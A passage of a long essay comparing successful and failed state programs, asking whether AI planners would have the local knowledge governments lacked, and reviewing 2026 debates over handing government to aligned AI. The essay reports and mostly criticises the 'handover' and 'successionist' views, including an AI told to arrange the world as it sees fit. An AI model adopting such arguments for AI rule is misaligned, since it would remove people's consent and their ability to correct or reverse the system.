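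The ratings also don't cover colonial schemes or revolutionary campaigns, the programs people worry about most. They cover World Bank projects, each of which has a budget, a closing date and a government that asked for the loan. Nobody has a comparable list of colonial and revolutionary programs, so their failure rate is unknown.

The ratings are more useful for comparing projects. In its 2024 review, the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group found that projects with better monitoring of results tended to have better outcomes. Monitoring may have helped managers correct mistakes, or competent managers may have been good at both monitoring projects and running them.

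### Smallpox: from mass vaccination to finding outbreaks

The eradication of smallpox is as clear a success as any program from above has had, and it is enough by itself to disprove the claim that such programs always fail. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *40 Years without Smallpox*. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977.

The older method was to vaccinate nearly everyone. The Soviet Union made smallpox vaccination compulsory and was free of the disease by 1936. Argentina also contained smallpox early through mass vaccination, as *Smallpox and immunisation policies in Argentina* describes. But in countries with crowded cities and few clinics, the disease could keep spreading among people the vaccinators had missed.

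In eastern Nigeria in 1966, the American doctor William Foege was short of vaccine and used what he had around known outbreaks. This became the main strategy of the World Health Organization's eradication campaign. *Smallpox*, a medical review, sets out the procedure:

1. Workers searched village by village for people with the rash and followed up rumours of cases.
2. They isolated each patient at home, supplied food, and hired a guard to stay day and night until the scabs fell off.
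3. They traced and vaccinated everyone the patient had met since falling ill, and everyone in neighbouring houses and in villages within 5 kilometres. They checked the names against a house-by-house census.
4. They telegraphed or phoned health officials wherever the patient had probably caught the disease or had since travelled.

The method suited smallpox unusually well because the virus had no animal host and almost everyone who could pass it on had a rash that a neighbour could recognize.

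*Smallpox Eradication* reports that Indian officials had to be persuaded that a strategy built on finding cases would work better than mass vaccination, and that at one time more than 150,000 field workers were searching for cases in India alone. They found thousands of unrecorded outbreaks. Reported cases rose because the campaign had become better at finding them. If managers had punished staff for the higher counts, staff would have learned to stop looking.

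The campaign also used force. The historian Paul Greenough's *Intimidation, Coercion and Resistance in the Final Stages of the South Asian Smallpox Eradication Campaign* (1995) describes how vaccinators in India and Bangladesh broke into homes and held people down, and warns that this could turn people against later vaccination campaigns. Coercion was easier to justify here than in Tanzania's villages, because refusing a smallpox vaccine can endanger the neighbours. But it may not have been necessary for eradication, since most people accepted the vaccine without being forced, and a team with more time might have persuaded some of the others. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* reports that Foege thought people in Nigeria came forward mainly because they trusted their own leaders.

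Smallpox was not always what people most wanted help with. In Bangladesh, vaccinators arrived during a cholera epidemic and could do nothing about it. Some historians also ask whether poor countries would have done better to spend the money on general health services.

Officials tidied up the record of even this success. Governments have as much reason to make their successes look better as authors have to dwell on disasters. *International Health and the Limits of its Global Influence* found that detailed data on Bhutan's outbreaks disappeared from view as officials prepared to certify that the disease was gone. Indian officials who wanted to control the story helped write the account that the certifying committee saw, though the disease really was gone.

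### Schools and seeds

The Indonesian primary schools that provoked a wave of Islamic schooling also increased men's education and wages. In *Schooling and Labor Market Consequences of School Construction in Indonesia* (2001), the economist Esther Duflo compared men young enough to attend the new schools with men who were too old, in districts that got many schools and districts that got few. Each new school per 1,000 children added 0.12 to 0.19 years of education and raised wages by 1.5 to 2.7%. Duflo found no such gains when she compared slightly older age groups, none of whom could have attended the schools.

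These gains are small per school, but the government built about two schools per 1,000 children across a large country. Suharto wanted both more schooling for Indonesians and more votes for his party. The program increased schooling but reduced his party's votes, so whether it worked depends on which aim one counts. Most families would probably have cared more about the schooling.

In the 1960s, plant breeders developed short, sturdy varieties of wheat and rice that could carry much more grain when farmers gave them fertilizer and water. Governments, American foundations and international research centres spread these and later high-yielding crops through much of the developing world, in what became known as the Green Revolution. Breeders improved some crops years before others, so countries benefited at different times depending on what their farmers could grow. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin,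 Hansen and Wingender, 2021) used these differences to estimate that the new varieties raised yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010. It also estimated that if the Green Revolution had started ten years later, income per person in the developing world would have been 17% lower in 2010. The population would have been 223 million larger, because higher yields slowed population growth.

The estimate for yields is more reliable than the one for income, which requires working out how an entire economy would have developed without the seeds. Neither estimate measures the environmental damage. Farmers in India's Punjab pumped groundwater faster than rain replaced it, and fertilizer ran off into rivers. In Indonesia, heavy spraying killed the natural enemies of a rice pest called the brown planthopper, which then destroyed large areas of the crop. In 1986, Suharto's government banned the use of 57 insecticides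 on rice. Fields planted with a single variety have some of the weaknesses of the Prussian spruce forests, but they can be changed much faster, because a new rice variety takes years to develop and a spruce takes eighty years to mature. Breeders kept replacing varieties as pests adapted to them.

### Land reform in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea

After the Second World War, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea made landlords give up farmland and sold it to the tenants who worked it. All three economies later grew very fast, and many scholars see land reform as one of the causes.

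The reforms changed who owned the land. South Korea almost eliminated tenant farming. In Taiwan's median township, the share of farm households that owned all their land doubled, from 32% in 1950 to 64% in 1961.

Theory also gives good reason to expect bigger harvests. A tenant who hands over half the crop gains only 5 kilograms of rice from weeding that adds 10, while an owner keeps all 10, so tenants leave some worthwhile weeding undone. Kim and Lee (2025) tested this in *Land Reform, Agricultural Productivity, and Human Capital Accumulation* by comparing South Korean counties. Rice yields later grew by about 5 percentage points more where the share of land farmed by tenants before the reform was 10 points higher. The link with school enrolment was weaker, at 1 point or less for primary schools, and could be due to chance. The yield figures come from 1933 and 1960, with a world war, the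 end of Japanese rule and the Korean War in between, so other changes may have affected high-tenancy counties differently.

Taiwan's land reform had weaker results. After capping rents in 1949, the government sold public land that had belonged to Japanese colonists, much of it formerly owned by sugar companies, and then broke up larger private holdings. Kim and Wang (2024), in *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961*, found that only the sale of public land raised rice yields, probably because farmers no longer had to grow sugar and could plant a second rice crop. The sale explains at most a sixth of the growth in yields during the 1950s. Breaking up private estates, the most celebrated part of the reform, pushed women out of farming and into factories but had no measurable effect on yields, perhaps because the resulting farms were too small.

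Economists also disagree about Japan's land reform. Kitamura's *Tillers of Prosperity* finds that farmers who became owners adopted more cheap farm technology and needed less family labour, which freed young people to move to the cities. Ramseyer's *The Fable of Land Reform* (2015) denies that the reform raised productivity, and argues that well-informed local elites had used leases to extend credit. İşcan's *Redistributive Land Reform and Structural Change in Japan, South Korea, and Taiwan* (2018) credits the reforms with at least half of the movement of workers out of farming in each country.

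Elsewhere, land reform has often done worse. *Redistributive Land Reforms, Agricultural Productivity, and Structural Change* (Mitra, Shifa and colleagues, 2026) used a global dataset and found that redistribution reduced output per hectare and kept more people in farming. The damage grew when governments redistributed land repeatedly, perhaps because owners who expect to lose their land stop investing in it. The East Asian reforms made tenants into owners at the landlords' expense, but the evidence that they launched the economic miracle is weak.

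### Heavy industry and technical books

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, took dictatorial powers in late 1972, and in January 1973 he announced a drive to build up heavy industry. He feared that American troops would leave and that North Korea would invade, and South Korea had no arms industry. The government chose six sectors, including steel, shipbuilding and electronics, and gave them tax breaks and cheap loans. In 1969 the World Bank had helped block a planned steel mill because it thought South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel, meaning the country would do better to make other things and buy steel abroad.

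*Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane 2025) compared the targeted industries with other manufacturing industries before, during and after the drive. Relative to the others, the targeted industries' output more than doubled and their labour productivity rose by over 15%. If an ordinary industry had grown from 100 to 150, a similar targeted one would have reached more than 300. The gains outlasted the subsidies, which the government dismantled after Park's assassination in 1979. Industries that bought steel, chemicals and other targeted products also expanded.

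Growth in the favoured industries doesn't prove that the country benefited overall, because the loans could have been used elsewhere and Lane did not count the costs. Kim, Lee and Shin (2021), in *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy*, found that the targeted industries grew quickly but did not become more efficient overall, because too much labour and capital went to the wrong plants. But Choi and Levchenko (2021), in *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy*, estimate that South Koreans would have been 3 to 4% worse off without the drive, mostly because firms learned by producing. That estimate comes from an economic model and does not cover what life was like under Park.

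Meiji Japan (1868–1912) also feared stronger foreign powers. Its engineers had no Japanese words for the parts of a steam engine. In 1870, 84% of the world's technical books were in English, French, German or Italian. One pioneer of cotton spinning had to wait a year for a Dutch translation of an English manual, because Dutch was the European language he could read.

Translators could invent Japanese words, as one did for the telegraph by combining the characters for "electric" and "message" into *denshin*. But readers would be lost if each translator invented different words, so the government had experts produce dictionaries, starting in 1862 under the previous regime. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, found that 74% of the technical translators they could identify were government employees.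 But *Translating Technology in Japan's Meiji Enlightenment, 1870–1879* reports that many translators published their books themselves, using cheap printing, so the state was not solely responsible for the growth in technical books. By 1890 there were more technical books in Japanese than in any language except English and French.

Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japan's exports until 1883, and about 60% from 1896 on. To test whether the books had helped, Juhász and colleagues measured how closely the vocabulary of each industry's technical manuals matched that of British patents. The match was close for textiles and poor for charcoal, which had little to gain from British inventions. Between 1880 and 1910, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster in industries whose match was one standard deviation closer. This pattern appeared only after the books became available,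 and it did not appear in poor countries without such books.

Japan had also built railways, banks and schools by then. Many other countries had railways and banks but did not industrialize, which makes the books a more plausible cause. However, anything else that helped the same industries at the same time would produce the same result.

### What the successes had in common

The table compares these programs with three failures on five features that might explain the difference.

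| Program | Single measurable goal | Tested locally first | Freedom to decline | Results visible to those in charge | Rulers depended on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox eradication | Yes | Yes | Mostly, until the last stage | Yes | No |
| Indonesian schools | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Not much |
| High-yield crops | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | In some countries |
| East Asian land reform | Yes | In Taiwan | Not for landlords | Yes | In Taiwan and South Korea |
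| Korean heavy industry | Yes | No | Very little | Yes | Yes |
| Meiji translation | No | By readers | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Tanzania's villagization | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Groundnut Scheme | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| Great Leap Forward | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Having a measurable goal does not distinguish the successes from the failures. Among the failures, Tanzanian officials counted people in villages, the groundnut planners counted acres, and Mao's officials counted grain. Whether anyone can fake the number seems to matter more. Park wanted $10 billion a year in exports, as the Korea Economic Institute's *Industrial Policy* recounts, and foreign customers had to pay for the goods. A single patient could disprove a health officer's report of zero smallpox cases. The Chinese harvest figures came from the people who would be rewarded or punished for them. Giving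 an AI system a clear target would therefore not be a safeguard in itself.

Local testing fits the successes and failures better. Foege's method had worked in Africa before India adopted it, breeders tried their seeds in local fields, and Taiwan made a small trial sale of public land in 1948. None of the three failures had a proper trial. Korean heavy industry is the exception. Park's planners borrowed much of their design from Japan and went straight to a national scale. This may have worked because a steel mill depends less on local conditions than a groundnut field does.

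When people are free to decline a program, their choices also test it. A farmer who dislikes a new rice can go back to the old one after a season, and Indonesian parents could send their children to an Islamic school. Villagization and the Great Leap left people no such choice. But the Groundnut Scheme failed even though it needed little coercion, since few people lived on the land. Coercive programs can evidently succeed, at least when their benefits don't depend on the cooperation of the people they coerce. Landlords in East Asia could not decline land reform, and Korean savers and taxpayers had little say over the cheap loans.

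The Groundnut Scheme also shows that visible results can end a failing program even when they come too late to save it. The harvests were plainly bad within two seasons, and British ministers shut the scheme down after a few years instead of letting it run for decades. In China, where fear and disbelief kept people from acting on the truth about the harvest, the Great Leap Forward went on until millions had died.

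Rulers who depend on a program's success have a strong reason to correct mistakes. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists had lost mainland China partly because they had lost the peasants, and they needed support in Taiwan's countryside. Park and the Meiji leaders feared for their countries' survival. But the officials who fought smallpox succeeded without any such fear, and Suharto could pay for schools out of oil revenue. A ruler's dependence on success also doesn't guarantee that a program will benefit ordinary people. Park needed steel for weapons, and he could have produced it while Korean workers stayed poor.

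Nine cases can't establish a rule, because five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways and most of those combinations do not appear in the table. Many of the entries are also judgment calls, and knowing that a program worked makes it tempting to see careful testing in it. The successes are no more typical than the disasters, since both are famous cases.

Another difference, easier to see in hindsight, is scope. Most of the successes gave people one new thing, such as a vaccine, a school or a book, and left the rest of their lives much as before. Villagization and the Great Leap changed where people lived or ate, how they farmed and whom they worked for, all within a few years, so a mistake in one part of the plan could ruin the others. A narrow program can still do harm, as when French doctors in Central Africa gave patients an injection that blinded some of them.

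## Would an AI planner have the knowledge that states lacked?

A smallpox vaccine works much the same in everyone, so vaccinators needed to know little about people beyond where they lived and whom they had met. Deciding where a whole village should live and farm takes far more knowledge. Tanzania's planners did not have that knowledge, but an AI planner might. More than a billion people now use AI systems, which do expert work in many fields and can read more documents in an afternoon than a ministry's staff could in a year.

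Computing power is therefore unlikely to limit an AI planner. The planner still needs the local knowledge that governments lacked because it was scattered, hard to put into words, out of date or hidden. AI helps a great deal with some of these problems and very little with others.

### Moving knowledge to headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens Hayek's case for leaving decisions to people on the spot. They model a firm, such as a café chain, with a headquarters and local managers. In the model, each café is worth something only to people who also know what the neighbourhood likes.

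If only the manager can have that knowledge, it is better for her to own the café. She will work harder at learning local tastes, because she could still profit from them if she fell out with headquarters. But if AI can turn her knowledge into data, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge, and coordinate all the cafés. The model then depends on four quantities:

- *N* is the number of managers.
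- *K* is the number of cafés whose information headquarters can process in time to use it.
- *λ* is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés.
- *α*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the uncoordinated value that a manager could get by working alone.

If the managers are all alike, central ownership is certain to produce more in total when

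*λ* > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + *α* × (*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and an *α* of 0.5, coordination has to make effort about 15 times as valuable to justify central control if headquarters can process only ten cafés, but only about 1.5 times as valuable if it can process all 100. AI could therefore make central control much easier to justify by raising *K*. Once headquarters can process every café, though, more computing power makes no difference, and the gains from coordination still have to be fairly large. They might be large enough for sharing out a river, since water that one farm takes is lost to the next, but probably not for choosing what each family grows in its garden.

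Firms began to centralize decisions in this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s, headquarters at the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to decide when each store should mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. However, cookies are a standard product, and customers who don't like them can go elsewhere. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb doubts that one can draw conclusions about command economies from a model of firms.

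Goldfarb also points out that knowledge can move from the center to local people. A franchise's headquarters often has marketing and supply skills that local owners lack, and AI could give the owners those skills. AI could bring an agronomist's knowledge to a farmer as easily as it brings the farmer's knowledge to a ministry. Whether the farmer or the ministry makes the decisions depends largely on who controls the system.

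### Finding the poor by satellite and phone

AI helps most with scattered knowledge, provided that the facts leave some record. Togo's government wanted to send cash to poor people in the countryside during the pandemic in 2020, but it had no register of who was poor. In a paper in *Nature*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) described how they helped to find them:

1. They used satellite images to estimate how poor each part of the country was, and the program concentrated on the 100 poorest cantons, which are small districts.
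2. Interviewers phoned thousands of people and asked about their households.
3. A machine-learning model found patterns linking the answers to people's phone records, such as how often they called or texted.
4. The model used these patterns to estimate how poor other subscribers were, and the program sent money to the phones of those with the lowest estimates.

This method wrongly excluded 4 to 21% fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government was considering. But it would have wrongly excluded 9 to 35% more than methods based on a full household register, which Togo did not have. It also could not reach anyone without access to a phone.

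Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) later compared three methods in Bangladesh: phone records, a formula based on a household survey, and nominations by neighbours. The survey formula was the most accurate, though phone records were more cost-effective for large programs. So AI was a good substitute when nobody could carry out a survey in time, but it was less accurate than a good survey. AI also can't settle what counts as poor, which was the main disagreement between Indonesian villagers and their government.

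### Skills that nobody has written down

People can often demonstrate a skill they can't explain, and machine learning can pick up patterns from the demonstrations. Some cars now drive themselves, although Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who made the idea of tacit knowledge famous, thought that no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill. A model trained on enough videos of cattle, with records of which animals later fell ill, could plausibly learn to recognize the signs of illness that a herder sees in the way a cow walks.

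Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* argues that understanding people is different from driving. In its example, a bank manager senses that something is wrong as a customer asks for more time to repay a loan. Anyone training a model on such meetings would have to decide what to record, and might keep the transcript but not the handshake. The manager also knows the town, and her reputation is at stake.

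The point about records is serious for poor rural districts, where hardly anybody has recorded what an AI system would need to learn from. The claim that more computing power could never close the gap is weaker, since people once said much the same about computers driving cars. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *High Modernism made our world*, treats the question as open. He notes that language models are neither the explicit rules that planners relied on nor the practical skill that Scott called metis.

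Language models can also use written and spoken accounts that officials couldn't. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) proposes using them to record cultural meaning on a large scale. Institutions usually rely on what the anthropologist Clifford Geertz called thin descriptions, such as a hospital's readmission rate, because they can compare and add up the numbers. A thick description also explains what something means to the people involved, but until recently only a person could write or interpret one. In Santiago, a count of houses made displaced families look as well off as those who stayed. Interviews about lost neighbours and long journeys might have revealed the problem before the children grew up.

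This proposal has not been tested. Kommers and colleagues list unsolved problems, including how to preserve conflicting interpretations and keep up with changing meanings. An official who could fund only one of two villages would still have to compare them, and a summary short enough to use would lose some of the detail.

Relying on AI could even reduce how much local knowledge there is to collect. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model people who learn about their own circumstances and thereby add a little to what everybody knows. AI advice on their particular case gives them less reason to make that effort. According to *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary from MIT's Stone Center, society's useful general knowledge could gradually disappear as a result. For example, a farmer who always plants what the system recommends stops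 trying other seeds, so neither the neighbours nor the system can learn how those seeds would have done. This is a theoretical result, and an AI that ran its own field trials might make up for some of the loss.

### Facts that expire and facts that do not exist yet

A sensor can report the water level in a well every minute, so AI largely solves the problem of slow reports for anything a sensor can measure. However, a model's description of people's lives also goes out of date. Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023) studied formulas that predict poverty from household characteristics in six countries. The formulas' accuracy fell by 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points a year, and programs typically waited five to eight years before updating them.

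New surveys can fix that, but a follow-up study in Togo found a problem that is harder to fix. Some eligible people had received the cash by lottery, so Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2023) could measure its effects. In surveys, recipients reported better food security and mental health than people who had not received the cash. Estimates based on phone records did not show similar benefits. The records had helped find poor people but were not good enough to tell whether the money was helping them, so an AI planner that relied on them might have cancelled a program that worked.

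Some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody tries something. Cosmos Institute's example is the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979 although its market research had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. No survey could have found the demand, because people came to want the device partly from seeing it. *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (Davidson, 2024) argues more generally that AI can process existing information but can't have knowledge that arises only when people act. This argument doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, although Davidson treats all AI as limited to narrow tasks, which is no longer accurate.

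An AI system could get such knowledge the way Sony did, by trying things. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (Mökander and Schroeder, 2024) describes how governments could use AI to run large policy experiments and adjust the policy as results come in. That would be an advantage over planners who never ran a pilot. But a family can't opt out of an experiment with where it lives the way a consumer could decline to buy a Walkman.

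### What people hide from a system with power over them

People change their behaviour when something depends on how they are measured. *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, an essay by Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier, mentions Amazon drivers who hung phones in trees to trick the system. In an experiment in Kenya, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) paid people according to how an app classified their phone use, and people changed how they used their phones. Decision rules that accounted for this worked better than ordinary ones, so a clever designer can limit the damage. In Togo, people had little chance to game the system because they did not know in advance that their calls would affect who got money, though this protection works best the first time a program runs.

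Keeping the rules secret has its own drawback, because people can't dispute a category they don't know they are in. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) uses the term high-tech modernism for the use of machine learning to organize social, economic and political life. The organizations that do this sort people into categories, as Scott's officials did, but the categories are much narrower and shift automatically as people react. American lenders once refused loans to whole Black neighbourhoods, which anyone could see on a map and campaign against. Later lenders gave each person a score, and some have used signals as obscure as how much charge a borrower's phone battery usually has.

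Janeway (2023), in *High-Tech Modernism*, notes that the idea seems designed for rich, fairly liberal economies, so it may fit poor or authoritarian countries less well. But an AI planner in any country would face the same trade-off. If it publishes its rules, people can game them, and if it hides them, people can't point out its mistakes.

What people disclose also depends on why the information is collected. *Hivemind* (2026), a design for sharing know-how inside organizations, cites research on workplace monitoring. Employees shared more knowledge when monitoring was meant to help them develop, but monitoring meant to deter them had no significant effect. This is only a correlation among employees, but it is consistent with the example of the farmer who undercounts his goats for the tax collector. Many people tell an AI chatbot about their debts or illnesses, perhaps partly because it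 can't fine them or take away their benefits. They would probably tell it less if it could. What AI systems learn as advisers is therefore a poor guide to what they would know as rulers.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Governments have already automated some decisions about poor people's lives. The results were disastrous in Australia and the Netherlands, though neither case involved anything like today's AI.

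Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, but the tax office had only annual figures, so the scheme divided these by 26. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income was A$26,000, so the scheme would assume they had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and demand money back. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

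A better model could have worked out people's real earnings from their payslips, but a clerk could also have done it by telephone. Officials had done more of this checking themselves before the new scheme left it to the people who got the letters. According to the 2023 royal commission report, government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging might be illegal. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal also found that averages could not prove a debt. The department continued the scheme without challenging those rulings in court. It had the information it needed to stop, but the government had budgeted for the savings.

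The Dutch tax office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to choose which claims to check, and Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model gave people without Dutch nationality a higher risk score. Parents who could not document a small part of their costs often had to repay a whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. In 2017 one of the tax office's own lawyers told managers that it had wronged parents and should compensate them, but the managers did not act on the advice. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

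Better technology could have removed some of the discrimination from the risk score, but it would not have changed the rule that turned a missing receipt into a ruinous debt. A more accurate model might even have done more harm, by finding more parents with small gaps in their paperwork. Mökander and Schroeder distinguish AI systems that don't work as advertised from those that work "too well" at achieving a narrow goal. Testing and audits help with the first kind, but the second needs a different goal, or somebody with the power to overrule the system.

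### The legibility trap

Many agencies try to prevent such harm by consulting the people affected. Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that consultation often fails because of how institutions record what people tell them. An agency decides in advance what it will record, such as the number of meetings held or concerns about data security. Objections to having the system at all don't fit those categories, so they go unrecorded. They call this the legibility trap, and looked for it in 22 documents about three American cases.

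Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to score the risk to children when someone reports possible maltreatment to its hotline. The county said that community engagement was a priority and that it had held six meetings about the project. But the people it consulted were mostly staff, service providers and other professionals. None of the documents lists families with children in the data among the participants, or records the objection that the algorithm treats poverty as a sign of danger.

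Detroit police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. Opponents later argued against it at council hearings, but the council extended the contract in 2020. A 2021 ordinance required a hearing and a council vote before the police could use new surveillance technology, but it exempted emergencies and let the police decide what counted as one.

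Oakland, in California, did better. Its council has to consider advice from a privacy commission and find that the benefits outweigh the costs before it approves surveillance technology. Pandey and Saxena attribute this partial success to four conditions:

- The law gave the city a way to say no before any particular proposal came up.
- The commission was independent of the police.
- The city had to justify the technology, so residents didn't have to prove it harmful.
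- The police had to report on its use every year.

Even so, a lawsuit accused the police of withholding documents from the commission, whose nine volunteers had no full-time staff.

The study is better at describing this problem than at showing how common it is. Pandey and Saxena chose three contrasting cases and interpreted documents without interviewing the officials, who may have discussed objections without recording them. In Detroit, the council heard the opponents and voted against them, as an elected council is entitled to do. A councilmember who supported the contract said crime victims wanted every available tool.

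Language models could help with part of the trap. An agency could use them to sort through every comment, including those that fit none of its categories. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) gives the example of an American air pollution limit that took three years and 700,000 comments to revise. Caputo also wants courts and the public to use AI to examine what agencies do, which he calls making the state "scrutable". This is roughly the reverse of Scott's legibility. They could also examine how agencies themselves use AI, since American federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses, 445 of them "high-impact".

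But understanding an objection doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. Detroit's council, for example, already knew what its residents had said. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on control over AI, finds that people's access to knowledge can grow while their ability to change or leave a particular system stays limited.

For now, some of the local knowledge also comes from staff who can overrule the algorithm. Pandey and Saxena cite an earlier Allegheny County study, which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-point gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated. Hotline workers used their own judgment to reduce the gap to 9 points. The smaller gap doesn't prove that they made better decisions about each child, but the county would have lost that correction if it had replaced them with the algorithm.

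### Amodei's hopes for poor countries

The best-known optimistic account of what AI could do for poor countries is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He imagined AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and suggested that developing economies might grow by 20% a year. About half of that growth would come from finance ministers and central bankers making better economic decisions with AI advice, and half from the spread of new technologies. At that rate, an economy would be about six times as large after ten years.

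Amodei was less confident that AI could improve economies than that it could cure diseases, because economies are complicated and depend on what people choose to do. He doubted that AI could solve the problem of planning a whole economy, and did not think governments should hand economic policy over to it even if it could. He also worried that people would refuse treatments that worked. So he mostly proposed that AI advise governments and invent things, which would require much less local knowledge than villagization did.

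AI systems have since come much closer to the abilities Amodei described, especially in mathematics and software. Poor countries have not seen anything like the growth he hoped for, though two years is too short to expect it. He also hoped that governments and philanthropists would help bring new medicines to the poorest people. In 2025 the United States, which had been the world's largest donor, closed its aid agency and cancelled most of the agency's programs, including health programs backed by good evidence.

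## Proposals to hand government to AI, and the objection from colonial rule

Amodei's 2024 essay was mostly about what AI could do for people's health and incomes. In the autumn of 2026, people in and around the AI industry argued openly about whether AI systems should govern.

In October, Scott Alexander, an essayist with many readers in Silicon Valley, defended the idea in *Against Against Handover*. He distinguished two views, which Parekh (2026) summarizes in *AI*. Successionists think AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even if humans suffer for it. Handoverists put human interests first, but think those interests might be served best by giving control to aligned AI systems, meaning ones that reliably pursue the goals people meant them to have. Alexander finds handoverism plausible, while almost everyone in AI safety rejects successionism. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism”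 Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label "successionism" hides a related group, who reject rule by AI but want transformed, "posthuman" versions of themselves to replace our species.

### From a guardian to a god

Alexander described five arrangements: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The first is named after Mustafa Kemal Atatürk. Alexander's earlier post *Book Review* described how Turkey's army staged coups to protect Atatürk's vision, and a Kemalist AI would presumably play the same role. Parslow's *The Mechanical Atatürk* describes a similar idea from a handful of Turkish thinkers who, after the 1960 coup, wanted to run courts and ministries on the principles of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things.

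In political philosophy, a night watchman is a state that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. Claude is Anthropic's AI model, so President Claude would presumably hold executive power. According to *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), Alexander seems to prefer a third arrangement. If people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. They could ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

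A defender of handover can treat the state as a service provider and argue that people who want safe streets, clean water and fair courts should hire whoever supplies them best, much as they would change banks. But a government makes laws even for people who voted against it, who can't leave as easily as a bank's customers can. It also decides which services matter, whereas a bank doesn't decide what its customers should want. Having a say seems to be part of what people want from government, too. The Indonesian villagers who could vote on their projects were much happier with them, even though they chose much the same ones.

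Other people accept handover without liking it. Someone who builds AI at one of the big companies told Teslo that handover wasn't the outcome they preferred, but they could see no other once superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) exists, and it was much better than everybody dying. This argument makes rule by AI look good by comparing it with extinction, much as Mill made British rule in India look good by comparing it with local despots. Neither comparison helps if a better option is available.

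### How many people want it?

Teslo, a scientist and writer who had recently moved to San Francisco, estimated that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the AI companies supports some version of handover. Teslo thinks the share is higher among people in core roles at those companies. Both estimates come from a few weeks of conversations rather than a survey, and they count people who are resigned to handover as well as people who welcome it.

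Most Americans would oppose handing government to AI even if the AI never went wrong. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) draws on a survey in which the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies would count as successes. Of those surveyed, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% took a negative view of a future run by AI, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI.

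Other polls had similar results, though their questions were about the pace of AI, not who should govern. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026 in which between 55 and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The range is wide partly because each pollster worded the question differently. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports another poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast.

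People may change their minds about AI government once they have seen it in practice. Parents in Benin with no schooling began to enrol their children after seeing what happened to neighbours' children who had gone to school. The polls therefore don't rule out future consent, but they do show that nobody could honestly claim to have the American public's consent now. Few polls have asked people outside the United States, who make up 96% of humanity.

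Consent is also Teslo's main objection. Teslo writes that it is hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or when most people would have agreed to one. The writer Jack Despain Zhou is blunter, stating "I do not consent" in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026).

Zhou also argues that no AI could be perfectly aligned with humanity, because humanity doesn't have one will to align with, and even a single person has conflicting wishes. Zhou concludes that any permanent settlement would have permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. Conflicting wishes alone don't rule out good government, since every government rules people who want different things, and some do it tolerably well. But they manage this partly by letting the losers try again at the next election. Zhou's argument is therefore much stronger against a handover that nobody can reverse than against one that voters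 can end.

### Amodei's denial

On November 25, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that executives at other companies were criticizing the view, which they thought was common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Critics pointed to a 2023 Anthropic slide that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

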